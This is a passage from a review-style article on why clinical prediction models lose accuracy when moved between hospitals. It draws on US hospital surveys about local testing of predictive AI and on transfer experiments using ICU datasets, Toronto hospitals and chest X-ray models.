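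Lasko and colleagues propose a compromise that would keep the information but confine the instability to one of two models. The first model, specific to each hospital, would use that hospital's records to estimate the patient's true condition, including causes and effects that nobody recorded directly. The second, shared by all hospitals, would predict the outcome from that condition. The closest thing to a test of this design is a model that used eye scans to identify which patients to refer to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. Its developers had built it in two stages, the first of which mapped the layers of tissue in the scan. When they retrained only that stage for the new scanner, the error rate on that scanner fell to 3%.

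That success owed a lot to experts being able to see and label tissue layers, which gave the first stage labels to learn from, whereas nobody can label the true state of 10,000 feverish patients. Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal. They also conceded that retraining a whole model at each hospital can be practical and effective, and defended the two-part design mainly for what researchers might learn from it about disease and how hospitals work.

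These arguments support using the traces in a model that a hospital trains on its own records and retrains when practice changes. They give much less support for using them in one fixed model that a company sells to hundreds of hospitals, particularly when the signals follow from a written policy that other hospitals may not have. Even a hospital that trains its own model takes a risk, since its practice may change before anyone notices, and doctors may order tests differently because of the model itself.

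### How large the losses are

Theory shows that accuracy can fall and under what conditions, but not how much it typically falls. The proof that a linear model can be arbitrarily bad relies on weights chosen to produce that result, and it does not show how often real inputs cancel in this way. Zhou and colleagues had no particular reason to think that missing data were the main difference even between their own two hospitals. The 4.8% figure also depends on its assumptions. If B had tested three-quarters of A's candidates instead of one-quarter, the risk among its untested patients would have been 3.1%, and A's model would have understated it by about a third instead of more than half.

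Theory doesn't determine whether accuracy will rise or fall either. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model can do better at a new hospital if more of the patients there are easy to classify. An average can also hide worse results for some patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, examined a method that is meant to include the true outcome among its predictions 90% of the time. It did so overall, but only 82% of the time for patients with few missing values.

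Lasko and colleagues found no experiments that compared the damage from developers' mistakes with the damage from differences in care. They believe, based on the structure of the problem, that differences in care cause many of the failures. The relative size of the two effects matters to a hospital deciding what to do about a failing model, because better development would fix only the damage from developers' mistakes.

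## Descriptive studies and surveys of how hospitals differ

Researchers have good figures on some differences between hospitals, including transfers, billing and record systems. They know less about how much data is missing from poor patients' records, and why. Several national surveys also cover which hospitals test models on their own patients. Such tests can show whether these differences affect how well a model works.

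### Complex cases at academic hospitals

Academic hospitals take in patients whom other hospitals can't treat. Rosenberg, Hofer and colleagues (2003), in *Accepting Critically Ill Transfer Patients*, measured how these transfers affected death rates in one university hospital's intensive care unit in the 1990s. Transferred patients were sicker on arrival than patients admitted directly, and they died more often even when compared with direct admissions who had similar diagnoses and severity scores. The researchers estimated that a unit where a quarter of patients arrive by transfer would appear to have 14 more deaths per 1,000 admissions than an equally good unit with no transfers.

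If transferred patients were only sicker, the difference would be covariate shift, which a model can handle if its training data included patients who were as sick. A higher risk at the same recorded severity is concept shift. The severity score misses something about transferred patients, perhaps that one round of treatment has already failed. A model could use transfer status as an input, but only if the hospital that supplied its training data received enough transfers for the model to learn from.

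Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, classed 6% of American general hospitals as major teaching hospitals, 43% as minor ones and 51% as non-teaching. A model built at a major teaching hospital therefore comes from an unusual kind of hospital, which is a good reason to test it elsewhere. It may still work at other hospitals if it doesn't depend on anything that differs between them.

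### Split care and missing social data at safety-net hospitals

Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, argued that poor people and immigrants are more likely than others to get care at several institutions. A program that identifies diabetes by looking for two diagnosis codes in one record would miss a woman with diabetes who has one code at a county hospital and another at a clinic in a different system. They also argued that poor patients may get fewer tests and drugs for chronic diseases, leaving further gaps in their records. They discussed these as possible biases and did not measure the gaps.

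Bourgeois, Olson and Mandl (2010), in *Patients Treated at Multiple Acute Health Care Facilities*, followed about 3.7 million adults who used hospitals in Massachusetts over five years and found that 31% went to more than one. This figure is for the whole state, so it does not show whether patients at safety-net hospitals are more likely to split their care.

Hospitals now exchange many more records electronically, but the exchange may not help a model. In its yearly technology survey, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asks separately whether doctors have the information they need from outside providers and whether the hospital's system takes in outside summaries without anyone retyping them. A model that reads only the local database is missing another hospital's lactate result even if a doctor can open it on screen. Some providers also have little to send. According to *Eliminating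 the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, more than 20% of office-based practices had not adopted record software certified to the government's 2015 standard by 2021.

Gaps in insurance could have a similar effect. Someone who loses Medicaid may skip visits for a year, so the record has no entries for a period when they were ill. A patient who can't describe symptoms in English may also end up with a thinner history. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither is backed by a count of the missing entries it accounts for at safety-net hospitals.

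*Hospitals' collection and use of data to address social needs* reports survey answers from 1,997 hospitals about whether they screen patients for nine social needs, including housing and food. A hospital that screens may still leave the field empty for most of its patients, so these answers don't show how often the values would be missing from a model's input data.

### Billing, case selection and record systems at private hospitals

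The effect of billing incentives on diagnosis coding is well documented, though the main figures are old. Medicare pays hospitals a set amount per stay based on the patient's diagnosis group, and it pays much more for some lung infections than for ordinary pneumonia. Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied the share of patients with pneumonia or other lung infections whom hospitals placed in the highest-paying group. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. Changes in patients' illnesses are unlikely to explain these differences. Medicare has since redrawn its payment groups, so the figures are out of date, but billing incentives still affect coding. If a model predicts a billing code,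 how often that code appears depends partly on who owns the hospital.

Horwitz (2005), in *Making Profits and Providing Care*, found that for-profit hospitals were more likely than others to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery, while government hospitals were more likely to offer unprofitable ones such as emergency psychiatric care. The two types of hospital would therefore tend to see different mixes of patients, even in the same city. Horwitz did not compare the inputs that a prediction model would receive.

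Record systems are easier to count. In the 2024 survey that Everson and colleagues used, 52% of hospitals had a record system from Epic, 20% from Oracle, 16% from Meditech and the rest from smaller vendors. The vendor matters for prediction because most hospitals get at least some models from it, but for-profit hospitals are an exception. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a report from the US government's health IT office, give the sources of the models in use in 2024:

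| Ownership | Models from the record vendor | Models from another company | Models built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 86% | 37% | 35% |
| Nonprofit | 89% | 50% | 54% |
| For-profit | 25% | 79% | 43% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because a hospital can use more than one source. Much of the evidence on models in daily use comes from audits of Epic's models, and these audits have little direct relevance to most for-profit hospitals.

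*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed its model can hardly compare its patients with those at the hospital where the model was developed.

### Two meanings of a sparse record

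The strongest evidence on informative missingness comes from studies within single institutions. Agniel and colleagues studied laboratory orders, and Rusanov and colleagues found that sicker patients had fuller records. This evidence suggests that patients with sparse records are usually fairly healthy.

Poor access to care can make missing tests a sign of higher risk. A man with heart failure who can't afford a doctor may have no laboratory results for two years, just like someone who didn't need any tests. A model trained mostly on well-insured patients will tend to predict a low risk for him because his results are missing. At a hospital where many patients have trouble getting care, the same missing results indicate a higher risk, so this is concept shift as well as missingness shift. Studies within single institutions can't show how often the meaning of a missing test changes from one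 kind of hospital to another.

In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2023) simulated missing data by deleting entries from intensive care records, then measured how well models could still predict diseases. Predictions worsened more for groups that tend to have less access to care or to seek less of it. They also worsened more when the researchers deleted medically related entries together, as happens when someone misses a whole course of care, than when they deleted entries at random. Because the researchers chose what to delete, the experiment shows how gaps could hurt these groups but does not measure how large the gaps are in practice. Intensive care patients are also among the most closely measured in any hospital, so the results may not apply to a clinic that sees a patient once a year.

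### Who tests models on their own patients

These differences would not matter much if each hospital checked a model on its own patients before relying on it. Some researchers want hospitals to repeat the check regularly. The American Hospital Association first asked hospitals about predictive models in 2023. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs). In *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, McDill (2025) calls it one of the first national studies of its kind.

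The association sent its survey to the head of every American hospital between March and August 2023, and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's technology complete it. The analysis covered 2,425 non-federal acute-care hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models built into their record systems. Among those that did, 92% used models to predict inpatients' risks, 79% to identify high-risk outpatients and 51% for scheduling.

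Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients. According to *Eliminating the AI digital divide*, these figures count hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. About 40% of all hospitals therefore used models and had tested most of them for accuracy, and about 25% used models but had not tested most of them.

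The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a group of hospitals. Nong and colleagues attributed the link with in-house development to the fact that a team that can build a model can usually test one. About 24% of the hospitals with models relied entirely on their record vendor's models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals were also less likely to test models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models for inpatients, perhaps because they thought administrative models could do less harm.

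Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The tool double-booked the slots of likely no-shows. If both patients came, each got less time with the doctor, so patients flagged as likely to miss appointments would have received worse care. The health system chose instead to offer flexible appointment times and help with transport and childcare. A hospital without staff who could examine the tool would probably have kept using it.

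Nong said in an interview that the next round of data should show whether the divide between rich and poor hospitals was growing. Chang and colleagues have since published the 2024 figures, which cover 2,080 hospitals. Overall, 71% used predictive models, and the share of users that had tested most or all of them for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. For bias it rose from 44% to 57%. The average hides a widening gap:

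| Hospitals | Used predictive models, 2024 | Tested most for accuracy, 2023 | Tested most for accuracy, 2024 | Tested most for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 44% | 55% | 53% | 43% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 60% | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 31% |
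| In a multi-hospital group | 86% | 66% | 76% | 62% |

The last three columns count only hospitals that use models. Testing for accuracy rose by ten percentage points at hospitals in groups and fell slightly at independent ones, though the fall could be chance, since only about 170 independent hospitals used models. Combining the columns shows that about 65% of hospitals in groups both used models and had tested most of them for accuracy, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals.

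The for-profit figures look odd because these hospitals reported testing for accuracy and bias at almost identical rates in both years, while other hospitals tested for bias much less often than for accuracy. Among for-profit hospitals that used models, the share with models built in-house also fell from 83% to 43% between the two surveys. The 2024 sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, and a few large chains giving one answer for all their hospitals could produce both patterns. Chang and colleagues say that decisions by whole hospital groups explain part of the large changes in where models come from.

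Some large gaps in model use between types of hospital disappear or reverse when researchers compare otherwise similar hospitals. Huang and colleagues pooled the 2023 and 2024 surveys and found models in 93% of teaching hospitals and 74% of others, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for size, record vendor, group membership and other characteristics. For-profit hospitals were about 18 percentage points more likely than government hospitals to use models before the adjustment and 8.5 points less likely after it. Hospitals that belonged to a group were 27 points more likely to use models, and those with a leading record vendor were 21 points more likely. This suggests that teaching and for-profit hospitals use models more often largely because of their groups and record vendors.

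### Safety-net hospitals in the surveys

Chang and colleagues do not report results for safety-net hospitals, and government ownership is a poor substitute for safety-net status because most safety-net hospitals are private. In the most recent survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write up clinical visits.

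Three of their measures could each identify a safety-net hospital. For each one, they compared the top fifth of hospitals with the rest:

| Top fifth of hospitals by | Difference in use of predictive models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients on Medicaid | +0.6 points | −3.5 to 4.7 |
| Care that nobody pays for | +3.9 points | 0.1 to 7.6 |
| Deprivation of the surrounding area | −6.0 points | −10.2 to −1.7 |

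The same survey can thus show safety-net hospitals using models slightly more than others, about as much, or less, depending on the definition.

The comparisons also hold other characteristics fixed, including operating margin and record vendor. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of serving poor patients. But if serving poor patients leaves a hospital short of money and unable to buy the leading record system, the adjustment removes part of the disadvantage it is supposed to measure. Hospitals in the top fifth by margin were 13 percentage points more likely to use predictive models than the rest.

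Nobody has published comparable figures on local testing at safety-net hospitals, and the evidence that they test less is indirect. KFF's *Hospital margins rebounded in 2023* reports that hospitals with many Medicaid patients were in worse financial shape than others that year, and Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals with high margins. Safety-net hospitals therefore probably test less than other hospitals. However, those that belong to a large group may have its central staff do the testing, so an average could hide a large difference between them and independent safety-net hospitals.

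Nong has also argued that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. The surveys support the claim about buying, since 23% of independent hospitals with models built their own in 2024, compared with 55% of those in groups. The claim about different patients remains unsupported, because the association doesn't ask whose patients supplied the training data.

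### How far the answers can be trusted

The figures are self-reported, and the survey question is broad. The association asks what share of models someone has "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital in a group of 40 can truthfully answer "all" with little local validation if analysts at headquarters tested each model on the group's pooled records, in which its own patients might make up 1%. The higher rates at hospitals in groups may therefore reflect central testing that would miss a problem at any one hospital.

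The form gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. A hospital could check both without checking calibration or how the model handles patients with missing values, even though theory suggests problems are likely to appear there.

Low figures for testing also partly reflect hospitals that didn't know whether their models had been tested. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with models answered "don't know" to the question about accuracy, and Chang and colleagues grouped them with those that had not tested. Another 11% had tested only some or a few of their models, leaving about 3% that said they had tested none. For bias, 21% didn't know. A technology chief not knowing whether a hospital's models were tested is also a problem, but a somewhat different one from the hospital not testing them.

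Small differences in which hospitals are counted also change the results. Using the same 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues report that 66% of hospitals with models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, while Chang and colleagues report 71%. Everson and colleagues included hospitals whose models ran outside the record system, where testing may be rarer. They also found that about 47% of hospitals with models tested most of them for accuracy and bias and kept monitoring them after introduction, while 33% did none of these for most of their models.

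The fall in the use of predictive models from 71% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 is not a real trend. The 2024 figure covers only models built into the record system and excludes hospitals that answered "don't know". The 2025 figure includes models outside the record system and counts "don't know" as no. The association also rewrote the question.

Only 58% of hospitals answered the survey in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. *From exchange to action* notes that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to respond, possibly because they lack resources. Analysts compensate by giving more weight to the hospitals of these kinds that did respond but, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, weighting can correct only for characteristics that the analysts know. If the hospitals that lack staff time to answer the survey also lack staff time to test models, the true rates of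 testing are lower than the published ones.

Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a smaller survey of executives at 27 health systems, conducted through interviews and questionnaires and organised by a centre at the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC and the research firm KLAS. While 92% tested AI products before using them, only 44% had a separate data system for testing. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on spreadsheets and other manual work, and 14 said that teams within their own organisation defined the same data differently. The sample is very small, and the survey covers all kinds of AI, including programs that write notes. Still, if definitions vary within one health system, similar inconsistencies are likely to affect a model brought in from another hospital.

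The national survey also omits the test results, so a hospital that kept using a model after it tested poorly gives the same answer as one that switched it off.

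## Experiments that move a model from one hospital to another

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital requires an experiment. Researchers usually run these experiments on stored records, which puts no patient at risk. They train a model on records from a source hospital, apply it to records from a target hospital, and compare its predictions with what happened to the target hospital's patients.

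The most informative experiments also train a local model on the target hospital's own records and test both models on the same patients. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained a sepsis model on records from many American hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.741 on other patients from those hospitals and 0.764 at a hospital in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.816 on the same Boston patients. Those patients were easier to rank, so the imported model's AUROC rose even though it did worse than the local model.

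A model's accuracy doesn't always fall when it moves to another hospital. In *Machine Learning–Augmented Traditional Analysis of Lactate vs Lactate-to-Albumin Ratio*, models that predicted death in hospital from sepsis had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72 when they moved from American hospitals to one in Boston, about the same as at the original hospitals. Only a comparison with a model trained at the Boston hospital could show whether it would have done better to train its own.

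### The public intensive care datasets

Most of these experiments use the same four collections of intensive care records, because researchers can access them without negotiating with each hospital. The stay counts and rates below come from Rockenschaub and colleagues, who calculated each rate using only the stays that qualified for that prediction.

| Dataset | Source | Years | Stays | Died in intensive care | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
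|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | One hospital in Boston | 2008–2019 | 75,652 | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |
| eICU | 208 hospitals across the US | 2014–2015 | 182,774 | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| HiRID | One hospital in Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2019 | 32,338 | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | One university hospital in Amsterdam | 2003–2016 | 20,636 | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |

Surgical patients made up 72% of admissions in Amsterdam but 34% in Boston, and the median stay was 24 hours in Amsterdam and 48 in Boston. An older Boston dataset, MIMIC-III, covers 2001 to 2012, so moving a model from it to MIMIC-IV tests the model at the same hospital and partly in the same years. This may be one reason why *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reported AUROC losses of only 0.010 to 0.048 among MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU.

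eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb cover only patients in intensive care. MIMIC-IV also includes many admissions that never involved intensive care, but most of these experiments leave those patients out. None of the four datasets comes from outside the United States and Western Europe. The three single hospitals are all academic. The eICU hospitals are more varied, but they all belonged to one provider's programme for monitoring intensive care patients remotely. The dataset gives each hospital's region, size and teaching status but not its budget or how poor its patients are, so researchers can't use it to test what happens when a model moves to a safety-net hospital.

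Another weakness is that many studies reuse the same records. The systematic review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than a quarter of intensive care models had been externally validated, and that about 83% of the validations relied on MIMIC or eICU. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, warns that many studies of overlapping patients provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. More datasets are becoming available, however. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) also used four newer ones, including one from Zigong in China.

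### Ranking and calibration among American hospitals

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) moved models among the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays. Each model used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 inputs recorded on the first day: age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and 12 measurements such as blood pressure. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital so that no model benefited from a larger training set, and averaged the results over 100 random samples.

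The median AUROC at the target hospital was 0.801, and the median loss compared with the source hospital was only 0.018. The middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. Some models had much larger losses. The model from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087, perhaps because that hospital's death rate was much lower than the others'.

Singh and colleagues measured calibration separately, using the calibration slope. To calculate it, they fitted the line

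log-odds of death = a + b × (log-odds predicted by the model)

to the target hospital's patients. The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with risks too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The median slope was 0.853. If a is 0, this means that about 7.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% die, as do about 77% of those with a predicted risk of 80%.

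Other models have been much further off. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality* tested a model for people with diabetes who had had a heart attack. On MIMIC-IV, the model's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.744 and its calibration slope was 0.527. It predicted that about 40% of the patients would die within 180 days, but only 26% did.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Standard recalibration applies one rule to all the predicted risks, which can correct risks that are too high or too low but leaves the patients in essentially the same order. In *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* (2026), a model of death within a year among patients with digestive cancers predicted far too few deaths in MIMIC-IV. Recalibration cut its mean squared error from 0.277 to 0.227 but hardly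 changed its AUROC of 0.676.

Alert thresholds can also fail, though not always because of the move. In *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) tested a model from eICU on 110 Boston stays. It raised no alerts at a threshold of 50%, a problem it already had on eICU patients.

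Singh and colleagues also compared the false negative rate for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients with the rate for everyone else. This rate is the share of deaths in which the model had not marked the patient as high-risk. The median gap was about 9 percentage points. The rate was higher for the minority group in some transfers and lower in others.

Chance probably explains part of that gap. The researchers calculated the median from the size of each gap, ignoring its direction, so random errors could not cancel out. Some groups were also tiny. One hospital had 74 minority patients, of whom about three to seven would have died at the death rates typical of these hospitals. When the researchers combined hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each, the median gap fell to 4 points, the median AUROC loss almost disappeared, and the median calibration slope rose to 0.968. Larger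 samples reduce chance differences, but more varied training data could also have made the models fairer. A good AUROC and calibration slope did not guarantee a small gap between groups, so hospitals need to measure that gap separately.

### Transfers between the United States and Europe

Rockenschaub and colleagues moved neural networks among all four datasets. The models predicted death in intensive care, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within six hours. They used 52 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, along with missing indicators. The AUROCs for kidney injury were:

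| Trained on | Tested in Amsterdam | Tested in Bern | Tested in eICU | Tested in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.885 (local) | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| Bern | 0.704 | 0.826 (local) | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 (local) | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 (local) |
| The three other datasets | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest losses as 0.200, but the Amsterdam model lost 0.240 in Bern. The losses also depended on the direction of transfer. The Boston model did as well in Amsterdam as the local model, but the Amsterdam model did much worse in Boston than at home. The researchers suggest that European units may treat sicker patients, so models trained there may not suit milder cases. The American datasets are also larger, which could have produced better models regardless of differences between the patients.

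Training on several datasets gave some protection against poor transfer. For sepsis, a model trained on the three other datasets beat the best imported single-source model at all four targets, though it still did worse than the local model. For kidney injury, the combined model never beat the best single source, as the table shows. It did avoid the worst results, which matters because a hospital seldom knows which source will suit it best. Its calibration was less good, because combined models often overestimated risk.

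The researchers also tried five training methods designed to help models generalise. These methods favour patterns that hold in every training dataset, or aim to improve performance on the dataset where the model does worst. None consistently beat ordinary training on the combined data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

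Combining datasets adds both patients and variety among hospitals, and *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) helps separate their effects. It tested how predictions changed when models were also given observation patterns, meaning when and how often staff took measurements. In models trained on Boston patients, the patterns improved predictions for other Boston patients but gave no clear benefit in eICU. In models trained across many eICU hospitals, they helped both in Boston and at eICU hospitals left out of training. They still helped when the researchers cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients to match the size of a Boston one. Variety among hospitals therefore seems to help even without additional patients, at least for learning which recording habits are widely shared.

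Moving a model between the same two hospitals can give very different results depending on the model. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied a MIMIC-IV model of death in intensive care to other hospitals' data without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.868 in Bern, 0.834 in eICU and 0.489 in Amsterdam, no better than guessing. They attribute the Amsterdam result to differences in patients and measurement, having checked that the inputs and units matched. But Rockenschaub and colleagues had also moved a model of death from MIMIC-IV to Amsterdam, and theirs reached 0.816, so differences between the hospitals can't fully explain the poor result. The two models also used different inputs and periods of the stay.

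Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a neural network that makes hourly predictions of septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low despite treatment with fluids. They moved it between MIMIC-III and Amsterdam:

| Tested in | Local model | Model from the other hospital | Model trained on both |
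|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-III) | 0.83 | 0.595 | 0.746 |
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.765 | 0.844 |

The 0.83 comes from the original 2019 study of LiSep. As with kidney injury, the Amsterdam model performed poorly in Boston. It was trained on much less data, since Amsterdam had only about a tenth as many patients with septic shock. The records also differed. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data, and Amsterdam gives ages only in bands to protect privacy. In Amsterdam, the positive predictive value was only 2.1% for the local model and 1.3% for the imported one.

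The AUROCs may also be too high because of an information leak. LiSep's inputs include diagnosis codes for the whole admission, which hospitals usually assign after discharge.

Tests in Asia are rarer but have had similar results. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) found that retraining on local data raised the AUROC of a model for older patients by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China.

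Models from different hospitals can also score the same patient differently. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared hourly scores for the same sepsis patients from models trained on MIMIC, in Boston, and models trained at Emory, in Atlanta. The median correlation between the two sets of scores for a patient was 0.54 in the MIMIC data and 0.59 in the Emory data. For roughly one patient in seven or eight, the correlation was negative, so one set of scores tended to rise when the other fell. Between models trained at the same institution, the correlations were about 0.9.

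### Academic and community hospitals in Toronto

Unlike those experiments, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared types of hospital. It used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs that included laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

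The researchers also built a detector for distribution shift that works without data on which patients died. It runs a model on patients from the source and the target and tests whether the two sets of predictions differ more than expected by chance. A hospital could use it before enough time had passed to measure the model's accuracy.

Models moved successfully from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. When a community model moved to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many alerts are correct, fell by 0.26.

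Subasri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between hospital types. Patients from nursing homes made up nearly twice as large a share of admissions at community hospitals as at academic ones, and the two types may also have differed because some hospitals were urban and others suburban. A third possibility is that the academic group provided better training data, with more than twice as many admissions and five hospitals instead of two. The result is therefore weak evidence that models trained at academic hospitals generally work well elsewhere. It is even weaker evidence about American safety-net hospitals, because public insurance covers hospital care for Canadian residents.

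Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model first trained only on community hospitals, but this difference is well within the variation between results. More data sometimes reduced accuracy. One model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as the researchers fine-tuned it on more community data. One academic hospital got its best results when the researchers left another academic hospital out of the training data. The two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a diagnosis group made up mainly of palliative care patients, for whom the model's predictions were least accurate.

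The study also examined changes in lab testing. In 2015 two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, but the detector found no shift. It did find shifts at another hospital when there were changes in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The paper is inconsistent about which change came first. After these changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change.

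These results fit the theory of missingness shift, because how often doctors ordered a test seemed to matter more than a change in how the laboratory measured it. But other things could have changed at that hospital at the same time, and the largest losses were in subgroups of patients, where estimates are less certain.

The researchers detected no shift from COVID-19 when they looked at the pandemic period as a whole, but a detector that examined 14 days at a time found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. They then simulated updating the model whenever the detector found a shift. The best version checked every 120 days and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. It performed better than updating on a fixed schedule. Longer training made the model lose useful older patterns.

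The paper reports that updating the model raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it alone. Even if the updated model was perfect, the old model's AUROC could have been at most 0.56, barely above guessing. The figure may be a misprint, so it is more believable that updating helped than that it helped this much.

The way the researchers filled gaps could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. They carried each patient's last value forward, then filled any remaining gaps backward from the next value. Suppose a doctor first orders a lactate test on day three because a patient is getting worse. Backward filling copies the high result into days one and two. If the researchers did this before the model made its prediction for day one, that prediction used a test result from two days later.

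Backward filling, which replaces missing values with later ones, would tend to raise AUROC at every hospital, but it could also distort the comparison between hospitals. A model that learned to use late test results at one hospital would lose some of that advantage at another where doctors ordered the tests for different reasons. The main article reports no comparison without backward filling. Rockenschaub and colleagues avoided the problem by filling gaps only with earlier values or, where there were none, the average from the training data.

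### Models that recognise the hospital

A model can appear accurate by detecting where a patient was treated, as work on chest X-rays has shown. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. A network correctly identified which of the two had supplied an image more than 99.9% of the time.

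The hospital alone predicted pneumonia well enough that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have given an AUROC of about 0.86. The pneumonia model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana University, where the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH was no help.

The researchers then changed only the pneumonia rates, by choosing which images to include. When the two sources had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, accuracy on the original sources rose, but accuracy in Indiana did not improve. A random test set from the training hospitals would have made the model trained on unequal rates look better.

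In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that imaging models also used signs of age, sex and race as shortcuts when predicting disease. Correcting for this reduced the gaps between groups at the source hospitals, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals.

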